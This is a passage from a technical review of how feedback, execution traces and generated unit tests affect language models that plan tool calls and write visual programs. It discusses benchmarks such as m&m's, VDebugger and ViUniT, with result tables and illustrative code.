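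Dropping those tasks removed most wrong tool outputs from the benchmark, and such outputs caused many of the failures in VisProg. The planners were text-only language models that received an image's file name but not the image. *m&m's* therefore measures planning under favourable conditions, on short chains whose tools mostly work.

### One faulty plan, three checks

In one task, a user wants to highlight the dog in a photograph by replacing it with a smiling-face emoji. The reference plan from Ma and colleagues has three tool calls. An object detector lists the objects in the picture, including the dog and a truck. A selection tool then picks out the dog, and an emoji tool replaces it with the smiling face.

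The plan below is an invented attempt at the same task and contains four faults. It is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and `<node-0>.objects` stands for the objects that call 0 returns.

```json
{"nodes": [
  {"id": 0, "name": "object detection",
   "args": {"image": "2329766.jpg"}},
  {"id": 1, "name": "select object",
   "args": {"objects": "<node-0>.objects", "name": "dog"}},
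  {"id": 2, "name": "image crop",
   "args": {"image": "2329676.jpg", "object": "<node-1>.object"}}
]
```

Parsing feedback comes from the program that reads the model's output. If a closing brace is missing, for example, the parser returns an error and nothing runs.

Once the model has added the brace, a rule check compares the plan with the tools' documentation before any tool runs. Ma and colleagues call this verification feedback. It tests whether each tool exists, whether it can accept the previous tool's output, and whether the argument names are right. Here the plan uses `name` where the selection tool expects `object_name`, so the message points to that argument.

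Execution feedback comes from running the plan. In the first call, two digits of the file name are swapped, so the detector cannot open the photograph and the model receives the error. When a plan runs without an error, the model receives its outputs instead.

With these three faults repaired, the plan runs but returns a close-up of the dog with no emoji, because it calls the crop tool instead of the emoji tool. The wrong tool passes all three checks because both tools take an image and a selected object, so the link between the calls is valid and running them raises no error. A person would spot the mistake at once from the output, but a text-only planner cannot see the picture.

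### More plans run, with no better tools

Ma and colleagues measured tool choice as the F1 score between the tools in a plan and those in the reference plan. Their pass rate is the percentage of plans that run without an error, whether or not their results are correct. The table shows both measures for models that wrote the whole plan in JSON and received only parsing feedback, then the change in points from adding the rule check or execution feedback.

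| Model | Tool choice | + rule check | + execution | Pass rate | + rule check | + execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8 | −2.9 | −2.6 | 28.2 | +18.1 | +10.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 42.3 | −3.5 | −2.8 | 38.1 | +29.9 | +33.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 31.5 | +39.8 | +23.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.8 | −0.9 | −1.6 | 75.7 | +10.3 | +9.0 |
| Gemini-pro | 69.4 | +1.2 | −0.1 | 77.3 | +13.3 | +14.1 |
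| Llama-3-70B | 78.7 | +1.5 | −0.3 | 92.4 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | −0.7 | −2.8 | 89.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 97.7 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 96.4 | +2.6 | −0.5 |

(Mixtral's changes in tool choice come from a second table in the paper, because the main one repeats Gemini-pro's figures in that row.)

**Whether the plan runs.** The weaker models gained most, and Llama-2-70B's pass rate more than doubled with the rule check. Nearly all of GPT-4's plans already ran, so it had little to gain. It averaged 1.05 turns per task with the rule check, so it revised at most about one plan in twenty. Parsing feedback alone added only 0.3 to 6.1 points to the pass rates of the six models that Ma and colleagues also tested without feedback.

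Most models got slightly better at naming arguments. Llama-2-70B improved by 12.9 points with the rule check and 9.0 with execution feedback, but most of the others changed by less than four points. The rule check tended to help more, probably because its message identifies the faulty argument, while a raw error from a running tool can be so vague that the model makes the wrong fix. Argument values hardly improved, and scores for exact matches with the reference values moved by less than three points for every model tested. Exact matching is a harsh measure for free text, though, because many wordings can be correct.

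**Tool choice.** Each kind of feedback lowered the score for seven of the nine models. Ma and colleagues read the revisions and found models swapping correct tools for wrong ones, or deleting them, despite instructions to fix only the faulty part. The checks could do little to offset this because neither a rule check nor a successful run shows whether a tool suits the request. A rule check only catches a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit its neighbour. In the notation of the first section, $h$ is close to zero for wrong tools that fit their neighbours, while each rewrite still has some chance of breaking a correct choice.

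Ma and colleagues did not include a resampling control, so some of the gain in pass rate may come from the extra attempts. This is less of a concern for the losses in tool choice, which are small. GPT-4's half-point change could easily be due to chance.

### Plans that run but are wrong

With execution feedback, Llama-2-13B's pass rate rose from 38.1% to 71.1%, but the share of its plans with exactly the right tools in the right order fell from 11.9% to 10.9%. Feedback mostly turned plans that crashed into plans that ran but were wrong, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that the model planned better.

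The gap is wide for the stronger models too. With parsing feedback only, 97.7% of GPT-4's plans ran, but only 70.6% had the right tools in the right order. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because a request can have more than one good plan. Ma and colleagues generated alternative plans, such as captioning an image instead of classifying it, and had people check the substitutions. Accepting these alternatives raised GPT-4's score by only 1.8 points. Whenever GPT-4 had all the tools right, it also had all the argument names right. But when the argument values had to match as well, its accuracy fell to between 41% and 43%, depending on the feedback, even with a lenient test for text.

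For weaker models, getting plans to run without crashing improved the final results. On 210 tasks, Ma and colleagues scored how closely each plan's output resembled the reference plan's output. The rule check raised this score from 12.3 to 25.4 for Llama-2-13B and from 49.5 to 55.2 for GPT-3.5, but only from 60.5 to 60.7 for GPT-4. Feedback about crashes seems worth having while a model still makes plans that crash, and GPT-4 rarely made them.

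Type checks miss many errors because very different tools share the same types. Cropping a photograph, blurring its background and pasting an emoji on it all take an image and an object and return an image. Type checks can also miss wrong arguments. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that makes a poster and a chart and then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Each step reads well on its own, and the plan passes a type check because both files are images.

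Some newer benchmarks no longer count a tool call as successful just because it runs. *ATP-Bench* (2026), which tests multimodal models that plan tool calls to add images to their written answers, counts a call as successful only if it is needed, suits the content, comes at the right place and has the correct tool and parameters. This is closer to what users care about, but unlike a pass rate, it requires judging every call.

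### Whole plans, single calls and code

Ma and colleagues also compared writing the whole plan at once with making one call at a time. Whole plans scored higher on tool choice for every model. With parsing feedback only, GPT-4 chose exactly the right tools in 70.6% of whole plans and 61.7% of stepwise ones. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 59.6% and 19.3%. GPT-4 did slightly better stepwise on the 70 tasks that need one tool, but on three-tool tasks it scored 57.1% stepwise and 67.4% with whole plans. The stepwise method also required about four times as much input text for GPT-4.

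This result seems odd, because a model that works stepwise has more information. Ma and colleagues found that the main reason was that models stopped too early. After a message that a call had succeeded, they often ended the task whether or not they had done everything the user wanted. Consistent with this, adding execution feedback lowered GPT-4's stepwise accuracy from 61.7% to 51.9%, and nearly all of the loss was on tasks that needed three tools. The model seems to have taken "Execution succeeded" to mean that the whole task was done, when the message referred only to the call.

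The prompt may have contributed to the gap. The instructions for whole plans required tools that would resolve the request "perfectly", but the stepwise instructions did not. Fixed advice in the prompt helped in the robot experiments, so a sentence about when to stop might have narrowed the gap here.

The tasks also favour whole plans. Ma and colleagues included only fixed sequences, so the right second call never depends on what the first one returned. They also removed most tasks in which a tool returns something unexpected, so a stepwise planner had almost nothing to react to. The comparison is good evidence about short, predictable chains, but provides little evidence about a model that has to look at one crop before it can decide where to crop next.

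Later results also favor planning all the steps at once, with similar limits. Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o plan for two sets of multimodal tools. Whole plans matched the reference 34.2% of the time on one set and 49.6% on the other, compared with 31.8% and 48.8% for stepwise plans. These gaps are small, and they graded the plans without running the tools, so stepwise planning had no real results to use. *Beyond ReAct* (2025) reports that a model trained to write a complete plan in one pass, paired with a separate executor, did better than stepwise agents on text-based tools and needed the fewest steps. The training makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from planning ahead.

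The last comparison was between plans written in JSON and in Python code. All models except Llama-2-7B chose tools about equally well in both formats, to within three points, but many more of the JSON plans ran. A common mistake in the code was extracting a tool's output incorrectly. The prompt made this mistake easy to make. For instance, it described the text generator as returning text, while the examples showed that it returns a dictionary from which the program has to take the text. Code also had little chance to be useful, since no task needed a loop or a condition. The gap in pass rate was smaller for the two CodeLlama models, which specialise in code. The discussion of larger tool sets below covers how 2026 models handle the two formats.

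### Feedback about the choice of tool

If ordinary checks don't affect tool choice because they contain no information about it, feedback that does should help. Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, allowing one revision per plan. In one condition, the model reviewed its own plan without any diagnosis. In another, a rule check listed links between tools whose types did not match. In the third, a small neural network flagged suspect tools and links and suggested candidates to replace or insert. The table gives results for plans written all at once. "Exact" is the percentage of plans whose tools and links all match the reference. The HuggingFace tasks chain together machine-learning models, and the Multimedia tasks involve editing and converting files.

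| Revision | HuggingFace: tool choice | HuggingFace: exact | Multimedia: tool choice | Multimedia: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 34.2 | 85.9 | 49.6 |
| Self-review | 78.4 | 31.2 | 87.0 | 48.4 |
| Rule check on links | 79.6 | 34.8 | 86.7 | 51.6 |
| Suspect tools and links named | 82.8 | 43.8 | 88.1 | 58.6 |

The rule check barely changed tool choice, as in *m&m's*. Self-review lowered the share of exact plans on both sets. Feedback that named the suspect tools and links raised that share by about nine percentage points.

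The neural network had an advantage over GPT-4o because Hao and colleagues trained it on up to 3,000 reference plans per dataset. They deliberately damaged some of these plans by swapping in a similar tool or removing a step, while keeping the types matched. They also gave the network counts of how often one tool followed another in the reference plans. Its feedback therefore partly conveyed how plans in that dataset usually look, much like the line about clothing in ViperGPT's prompt.

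Bad advice about tools also made plans worse. When Hao and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler one that could not use the plan's structure, the tool-choice score on the HuggingFace tasks fell to 75.8, nearly four points below the score for unrevised plans.

Other recent experiments support the view that the content of the message matters, though most are less closely related to image tasks. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other recent models as planners for control systems. With detailed feedback, GPT-5 completed 87.9% of tasks. Another version sent feedback at the same points but reported only that an error had occurred, and it had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions tested. This error-only version works like Verma's placebo. Here the detail did help, which fits Arimbur's finding that stronger models benefit more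 from repair.

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) found that an agent using text-based tools did worse without its checking and replanning loop. This comparison also lacks a resampling control. In the same study, replacing the tools' plain-language interface with their raw technical schemas caused the largest loss.

For images, the nearest evidence comes from charts. In *Text2Vis* (2025), an agent that answers questions by writing code for a chart received feedback on its answer, its code and the rendered chart. Its performance dropped significantly when any one type of feedback was removed. A rendered chart can reveal faults that an interpreter would not report, such as overlapping labels.

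But a critic that uses images can also be wrong. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gave multimodal web agents feedback from a model that judged their progress. In one run, the agent completed the task correctly, but the judge rejected the result, and the agent changed course and failed. In another, the judge found a real mistake, but the agent still could not finish. These two cases don't show how often such failures happen. A parser or a type check would not have caused the first failure, though, because neither checks whether the user got what they wanted.

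Models also struggle with arguments, at least with larger tool sets. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models on 232 tools, accessed through the Model Context Protocol, in tasks where later calls need files produced by earlier ones. The models had persistent trouble getting arguments right and structuring the chain of calls. GPT-4 got argument names almost perfectly right in *m&m's*, but with only 33 simple tools and a full list in the prompt, so that result probably would not carry over to a set as large as the one in *M³-Bench*.

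## Debugging visual programs from their execution trace

An execution trace contains more information than a type check or an error message because it records what each line of a program did. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to debug visual programs from such traces. The programs were a sensible target because they caused 49% to 62% of the errors in 100 hand-checked examples from each of three benchmarks. The other main cause was mistakes by the vision models that the programs called.

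### Marking the faulty span and rewriting it

VDebugger repairs programs that use ViperGPT's functions. It divides the work between a critic and a refiner, both fine-tuned versions of the code model CodeLlama.

1. An interpreter runs the program and records each line executed, each variable created or changed, any error, and the returned value.
2. The critic reads the program and the trace and estimates the probability that the program is correct. If this is above 0.5, the answer stands.
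3. Otherwise the critic marks the span it considers faulty, which can be anything from one word to several lines.
4. The refiner rewrites only that span, and the loop starts again with the new program, for up to three rounds.

Neither model receives the image. An image region appears in the trace only as coordinates, so the critic has to work from code, numbers and words.

The question in the paper's opening example is whether the skiers in a photograph wear jackets of the same colour. The program below is an invented version with the same kind of fault as the paper's program.

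```python
def execute_command(image):
    skiers = ImagePatch(image).find("skier")
    colors = set()
    for skier in skiers:
        colors.add(skier.simple_query("What color is the jacket?"))
    return bool_to_yesno(len(colors) > 0)
```

Suppose the detector finds two skiers, and the question-answering model returns "red" for one and "blue" for the other. The program runs without an error and returns "yes", which is a plausible answer. But the trace lists two values in `colors`, which contradicts "yes", so the critic can mark the last line and the refiner can change the condition to `len(colors) == 1`.

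If the question-answering model had wrongly returned "red" for both skiers, the corrected program would also return "yes", and nothing in its trace would look wrong. A perception error becomes visible in the trace only if it leads to something odd, as it did with the question "Is this a bookcase or a bed?" The detector reported a bed that was not there, and the program returned "bookcase or bed", which the critic rejected. The first rewrite produced the same answer, but the second compared the whole picture with each of the two words and returned "bookcase".

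Traces can also help diagnose crashes. In another of the paper's examples, a matching function returns 0, the position of the best match in a list, instead of the image region the program needs. The next line crashes when it tries to query that number as if it were an image region. An error message shows only the line that crashed, while the trace also shows the line where the variable became 0.

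### Training data from damaged programs

To train the critic and refiner, Wu and colleagues needed many pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, that differed in a known place. They generated these automatically from benchmarks with known answers. CodeLlama-7B wrote a program for each question, and they kept the programs that gave the right answer. They then blanked out a random part of each program, had a model fill the gap, and kept the new version if its answer was wrong.

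The trouble is that a competent code model usually restores the original. On TallyQA, a benchmark of counting questions, always choosing the likeliest token damaged only 3.7% of the programs. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded the likeliest token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $i^*$ is the likeliest token, they sampled from

$$p_i^{\text{tail}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = i^* \\ \dfrac{p_i}{1 - p_{i^*}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

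For example, if the model gives `==` a probability of 0.6, `>` 0.3 and `>=` 0.1, the rule sets `==` to 0 and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The rule applies to a limited number of tokens, and only where the gap in probability between the most likely token and the next is less than 0.9. This avoids changing tokens such as a closing bracket, where any alternative would probably be nonsense.

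The share of programs successfully damaged rose to 38.9% on TallyQA and from 15–25% to 41–46% on the other three training sets. The faults also became more varied. The earlier method had mostly produced programs that used a variable before creating it, which an interpreter would catch anyway. The final training data contained about 47,700 pairs.

The labels are noisy because a faulty program can still produce the right answer. Wu and colleagues checked 100 programs from each training set and found that 13% to 19% of those labelled correct were faulty on three of the sets. The figure was 40% on NLVR, where the questions are true-or-false and a faulty program can easily get the right answer by chance. To include naturally occurring faults, they also trained the critic on CodeLlama's original failures, labelling a program incorrect whenever its answer was wrong. Some of those programs were probably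 sound and failed only because a vision model made an error. The critic may therefore have learned to predict wrong answers rather than identify faulty code.

### Trained and untrained debugging

Wu and colleagues compared VDebugger with two zero-shot methods, SelfDebug and LDB, in which CodeLlama debugged programs without being trained to. SelfDebug normally relies on unit tests, which are small checks with known results. Visual programs have none, so Wu and colleagues gave it execution feedback instead. LDB goes through a program block by block, using the variables' values before and after each block. In the table, 7B and 13B are the two sizes of CodeLlama. The first three rows give percentage accuracy and the RefCOCO rows give IoU. RefCOCOg has longer descriptions than RefCOCO.

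| Benchmark | Vision model alone | 7B, no debugging | 7B, SelfDebug | 7B, LDB | 7B, VDebugger | 13B, no debugging | 13B, SelfDebug | 13B, LDB | 13B, VDebugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.7 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 48.1 |
| TallyQA | 29.9 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| NLVR | 55.4 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
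| RefCOCO | 55.0 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 41.2 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| RefCOCOg | 50.1 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 46.2 | 50.8 | 58.3 |
| Mean | 47.9 | 51.7 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 48.3 | 55.5 |

Wu and colleagues write that the zero-shot methods slightly hurt performance. That is fair for SelfDebug with the 7B model, but with the 13B model it lowered the mean score by 8.5 points and the scores on the first two RefCOCO benchmarks by more than 15. They blame the limited debugging ability of small models, but this doesn't explain why the larger of the two did so much worse.

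The zero-shot results extend what Stanic and colleagues found when they showed code-bison its failed code and an error message. More detailed feedback did not make debugging effective without training. Training helped slightly, with average gains of 1.9 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 13B model.

It is also unclear how much better the debugged programs are than direct answering. On GQA, debugging moved the 7B system from 1.6 points below its own question-answering model to 1.6 points above it. With InstructBLIP, a stronger question-answering model, direct answering scored 48.3%, programs without debugging 48.4% and debugged programs 51.1%.

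A version of VDebugger trained on all the training sets also improved results on two tasks it had not seen. It gained 2.3 points with the 7B model and 1.0 with the 13B model on COVR, where the number of images varies by question. It gained less than a point on finding objects in satellite and aerial images. So the training probably taught the models something about debugging that doesn't depend on the conventions of particular datasets.

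### Better diagnosis, hardly better repair

Wu and colleagues also trained a version without the trace, to separate the trace's effect from the effect of training. The next table compares the two versions for the 7B model. Critic accuracy is the percentage of programs that the critic correctly judged to be right or wrong, and refiner success is the percentage of incorrect programs that the refiner fixed.

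| Benchmark | Critic, no trace | Critic, trace | Refiner, no trace | Refiner, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 69.6 | 73.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| TallyQA | 56.3 | 72.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| NLVR | 66.1 | 67.3 | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| RefCOCO | 71.9 | 80.9 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| RefCOCO+ | 70.4 | 77.4 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| RefCOCOg | 64.5 | 73.1 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Mean | 66.5 | 74.1 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The execution trace raised critic accuracy by 7.7 points on average but refiner success by only 1.0 point. In 59 GQA examples checked by hand, the critic marked the right place 74% of the time. But even with the trace, the refiner fixed only about one in ten incorrect TallyQA programs. In counting tasks, the detector may have missed an object, in which case rewriting the code is unlikely to help.

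More than half of the improvement in final scores did not depend on the trace. Mean performance rose from 51.6 without debugging to 52.9 with a critic and refiner that had no trace, and to 53.8 with the trace. The last figure may be slightly too high, because the paper gives VDebugger's RefCOCO+ score as 53.9 in this comparison but 52.3 in the main results. With the lower score, the mean is 53.6, so the trace contributed between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Some of the other 1.3 points may come from having another attempt, since there was no resampling control.

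Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures in LLM-Generated Code*, offer an argument that helps to explain why the trace mainly improved diagnosis. Let $L$ be the faulty line, $\tau$ the trace, $y$ the returned value and $b$ the verdict that the value is right or wrong. For a fixed program and test, the trace determines the value, and the value determines the verdict. Information about the fault can only be lost along the way:

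$$I(L; b) \le I(L; y) \le I(L; \tau)$$

Here $I(L;\cdot)$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about $L$. Identifying the faulty line among 32 equally likely candidates takes 5 bits, and a verdict can supply at most one. The trace can supply more, though a model may fail to use it. This information helps locate the fault, but VDebugger's refiner already receives the marked span, so the trace has less to add at that stage. The refiner needs a better idea of what the code should do.

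The break-even condition from the first section shows how narrow the margin was on TallyQA. The 7B system started at $p = 0.454$, and its refiner success rate was $r = 0.103$. The critic's overall accuracy does not separate missed faults from false alarms, so this estimate assumes it was equally accurate on right and wrong programs, which gives $h = 0.721$ and $a = 0.279$. In a single round, repairs would then add $0.546 \times 0.721 \times 0.103$, or about 4.1 points. The measured gain was 1.0 point, so false alarms must have removed about 3 points, and about a quarter of needless rewrites must have broken a right answer. At these rates, the debugger would lower accuracy once more than about 52% of the original programs were right.

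The same calculation overestimates the gain on GQA. It predicts nearly nine points, even assuming that every needless rewrite broke a right answer, but the measured gain was 3.2 points. This may be because the refiner's 47.7% success rate was measured on easier faults than those in the test programs.

Tests with other code models fit the condition only loosely. VDebugger's 7B version raised the mean score by 2.4 points for programs from CodeLlama-70B and 2.2 for those from GPT-3.5. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which had the best mean before debugging, the paper reports a gain of 1.9 points, but its own averages give 0.9. On NLVR, debugging slightly lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score from 67.9%, but raised GPT-3.5's from 63.9% to 68.8%. The gain depends on both a code model's starting accuracy and the kind of mistakes it makes.

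Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, after which scores levelled off or fell slightly. *VisCoder2* (2025) found a similar pattern when models including GPT-4.1 debugged code for charts and other graphics, but it measured only whether the code ran, not whether the result was right. Three rounds of VDebugger increased the time per question by 56%, from 3.1 seconds. The critic and refiner together took less than 0.2 seconds, so most of the extra time went on rerunning the programs and their vision models.

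### Traces in ordinary code

Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) tested traces on ordinary code with PySnooper, the tracing software that VDebugger uses (*Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fix faulty programs from three collections, giving them either a failing test alone or the test plus a trace. The trace helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. On the remaining collection, which contained student programs, the trace lowered GPT-4's share of correct fixes from 79.1% to 73.7%.

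On the two collections where GPT-4 benefited, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones. Having a language model shorten the traces gave more consistent results. Length is probably less of a problem for visual programs, because 68% of those in VDebugger's data had no loop, so a trace would usually have only a few entries.

Adnan and Kuhn compared repairing programs from traces with sampling new ones. They first gave four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, up to five chances to repair each program using error messages. For tasks where the last program ran but failed a test, they then either showed the model that program with its variables' values added as comments or asked it for new programs. Each method could generate up to six programs per task.

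On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the models repaired 299 of 1,014 failures with traces and 227 by resampling. The paper's summary gives a lower rate for traces, 26.7%, which is still above the 22.4% for resampling. The advantage of traces was small for the 7B model, at 93 repairs against 84, and much larger for the 72B model, at 58 against 34. With traces, the models resubmitted an identical program after 8% of failures, compared with 28% when they received only error messages. This suggests that a trace can counteract some of the anchoring that Verma found.

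On competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, resampling repaired 29 of 449 failures and using traces repaired 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that these failures more often come from a wrong method or a misread problem. In those cases, the trace accurately records a program that does what the model intended, but the intention was wrong. They did not label the causes of failure, so this remains a hypothesis.

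Even the favourable result came from BigCodeBench prompts that included the correct output for the failing test, which the model could compare with the actual output. Visual programs lack this reference. In the skiers example, the critic had to infer from an inconsistency that something was wrong.

### Describing the image, or repairing the tool

In *De-fine*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the code model richer feedback instead of training a debugger. GPT-3.5 wrote each program in commented blocks. A small vision-language model then captioned the image regions that the program had found and checked whether they matched the comments. A language model reviewed the text values, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole program using both sets of feedback and any compiler messages. In one example, the question was what some bottles of Coke cost at $1 each. The visual feedback included an offer of a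 half-price second bottle, which a trace of boxes and counts would not have contained, and the revised program applied the discount. On GQA, accuracy was 52.6% without feedback, 52.9% with compiler messages alone, 53.9% with text feedback alone, 54.5% with visual feedback alone and 55.3% with all three. Compiler messages helped little because most programs already ran. Feedback thus improved untrained GPT-3.5's accuracy, whereas it had lowered untrained CodeLlama's, though the GPT-3.5 result had no resampling control. The captions also gave GPT-3.5 new information about the image, but Gao and colleagues concluded from a further test that this did not account for the whole gain.

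*CLOVA*, a system published in 2024 by Gao, Du and colleagues, repairs the tools a program calls, because rewriting the program cannot teach a detector to recognise an object it misses. In one example, a program had to name the colour of a glove, but the detector found no glove. The program therefore ran the colour question on the whole picture instead of a crop and returned "white", although the glove was brown. A language model received the correct answer, the program and text descriptions of every intermediate result, and identified the detector as the cause. CLOVA then collected labelled pictures of gloves and used them to learn a small set of extra inputs for the detector, leaving the detector itself unchanged. On 500 GQA questions it scored 54.6%, against 49.8% for VisProg, and on image editing it scored 65.4% against 40.2%. Most of the improvement on GQA came from storing right and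 wrong programs as examples for the language model, which raised accuracy from 46.4% to 51.6%. Updating the visual tools added another 3.0 points. CLOVA needs a person or a known answer to identify failures, and it assumes that at most one tool per task needs repair.

### With newer code models

The VDebugger results are from 2024 and its code models are now old, which can matter a lot. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that when CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs for ViperGPT, an incorrect program reduced accuracy on one task to almost 0%.

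Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Wan and colleagues reran VisProg in 2025 with DeepSeek-V3 writing the programs, checked 100 examples from each of three benchmarks by hand, and found very few incorrect programs. VDebugger's 49–62% therefore probably doesn't apply to current systems, though the comparison isn't exact. VisProg's programs for these tasks use only five kinds of module, so they offer fewer opportunities for mistakes than ViperGPT's Python code.

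Reducing program errors did not make programs more accurate than direct answering. On GQA, the vision-language model InternVL1.5 scored 63.2% by itself and 56.3% as the question-answering tool in VisProg. VisProg scored 56.2% when both its detector and its question-answering model were replaced with newer ones. If the loss comes from splitting the question into steps, a debugger that makes the code carry out those steps exactly as intended would not close this gap.

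Programs help more when their tools compute something the model cannot. In *pySpatial* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini writes programs that reconstruct a room in 3D from a few photographs and render it from new viewpoints. Accuracy on questions about room layout rose from 45.6% with direct answering to 58.6% with the programs. The system runs each program once, with no debugging loop.

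In the most successful recent use of execution feedback on visual programs, the debugging happens before the system is used. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one program for a family of tasks, such as mazes, and test it on training images with known answers. After each version, the model received the errors, intermediate images and measurements, and a list of which examples the change had fixed or broken. The system kept the best version and made no further changes to it. It also learned a rule for when to trust the program's answer and when to leave the question to an ordinary tool-using agent.

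Across four benchmarks, VisualCoding raised mean accuracy to 76.1%, from 66.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools. Some of this gain came from having labelled examples at all, since the best competing method, which turned experience from training tasks into written advice, reached 71.7%. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain all of the gain, because on four of the twelve task families in one benchmark, VisualCoding solved more questions in a single run than the ordinary agent solved at least once in four tries. On reading text in images, one of those four families, VisualCoding solved 87.5% and the ordinary agent 72.5%.

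The repaired programs also helped weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 34.7% to 63.7% when it could use them, because the stored programs computed the answers to many of the questions. This approach works for recurring tasks that have a definite procedure and labelled examples. The labels reveal silent errors that VDebugger's critic had to predict without them, but no labels exist for a new kind of question about a new photograph.

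*VETR* (2026) locates and fixes errors without a language model. Its programs draw graphics, and a common fault is that a later line overwrites a value set by an earlier one. The system records the overwritten values as the program runs and turns them into candidate edits. This avoids the weak refiner that limited VDebugger, but only for faults whose correction is already in the trace.

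## Testing visual programs that run but may be wrong

An execution trace shows what a visual program did with one image. If faulty logic happens to give a sensible answer for that image, nothing in the trace looks wrong, and the fault may show only on a different image. *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ViUniT, a system that tests programs on generated images. Each unit test pairs an image with the answer a correct program should give.

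### Right answers from wrong programs

Panagopoulou and colleagues examined 100 programs that CodeLlama-7B had written for GQA questions and that had given the right answer. They found that 33% of the programs were incorrect and 23% needed significant rewriting. These shares are rough, because the two experienced Python programmers who graded the code often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.24 when using four grades and 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two.

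A program that gets the right answer by luck is a problem when developers reuse it, train a model on it or put it in a prompt as an example, though it does no harm to someone who asks one question about one photograph. Stanic and colleagues, for instance, automatically selected example programs by their score on known answers.

Some wrong logic may come from the prompt. ViUniT's documentation for the code model puts the coordinate origin in the upper left corner, so a larger vertical coordinate is lower in the picture. But two of the four worked examples for GQA treat a larger value as nearer the top. A model that imitates them could write a program that runs without an error but confuses up and down.

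### From a question to a test score

ViUniT's main experiments used five tests per question, made in four steps.

1. A language model, Llama-3-8B, reads the question and writes image captions with expected answers. It does not receive the photograph.
2. A selection step keeps a varied set of captions.
3. An image generator draws a picture for each one.
4. An interpreter runs the program on each picture. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a crash −0.1. The program's score is the average.

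The selection step first takes one test for each distinct expected answer. It then fills the remaining places with captions unlike those already chosen. If $E$ turns a caption into a vector and $S$ is the set chosen so far, the next caption is

$$t_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{t \notin S}\; \min_{s \in S} \lVert E(t) - E(s) \rVert$$

This version, from the supplement to the conference paper *ViUniT* (2025), measures the distance to the nearest chosen caption. The 2024 version of the paper gives the distance to the farthest one, which would allow near-duplicates. For example, if captions at 0 and 10 on a line were already chosen, that rule would select a new caption at 9.9 over one at 5.

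Accuracy rose most as the number of tests increased from one to five. With more tests and candidate programs, hiding the program from the model writing the tests also helped.

### A program that never checks the position

One repair example in ViUniT's prompt contains a faulty program for determining whether the blue ball is inside the box. The version below is shortened but has the same fault.

```python
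def execute_command(image):
    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    balls = scene.find("ball")
    blue = [b for b in balls if b.verify_property("ball", "blue")]
    boxes = scene.find("box")
    return bool_to_yesno(len(blue) > 0 and len(boxes) > 0)
```

Suppose the original photograph shows a blue ball in a box. The program returns "yes", which is right, but it never compares the two positions. The example's five tests expose this:

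| Generated image | Expected answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A blue ball outside a box | no | yes |
| A red ball inside a box | no | no |
| A blue ball inside a box | yes | yes |
| No ball and no box | no | no |
| Several blue balls, all outside boxes | no | yes |

The faulty program scores 0.6 because it passes only the second, third and fourth of the five tests. A corrected version compares the borders of the ball with those of the box and passes all five. The three tests that the faulty program passes cover both possible answers, so the tests also had to include a blue ball outside a box to expose the error.

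An earlier method, *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), had a language model write code that checks a program's answer for its data type, format and meaning, for example that the answer to a colour question is a colour. With Llama-3-8B writing the code, these checks raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points, to 46.1%. They would have missed the fault here, because "yes" is a valid type of answer to the question about the ball.

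### Choosing among five programs

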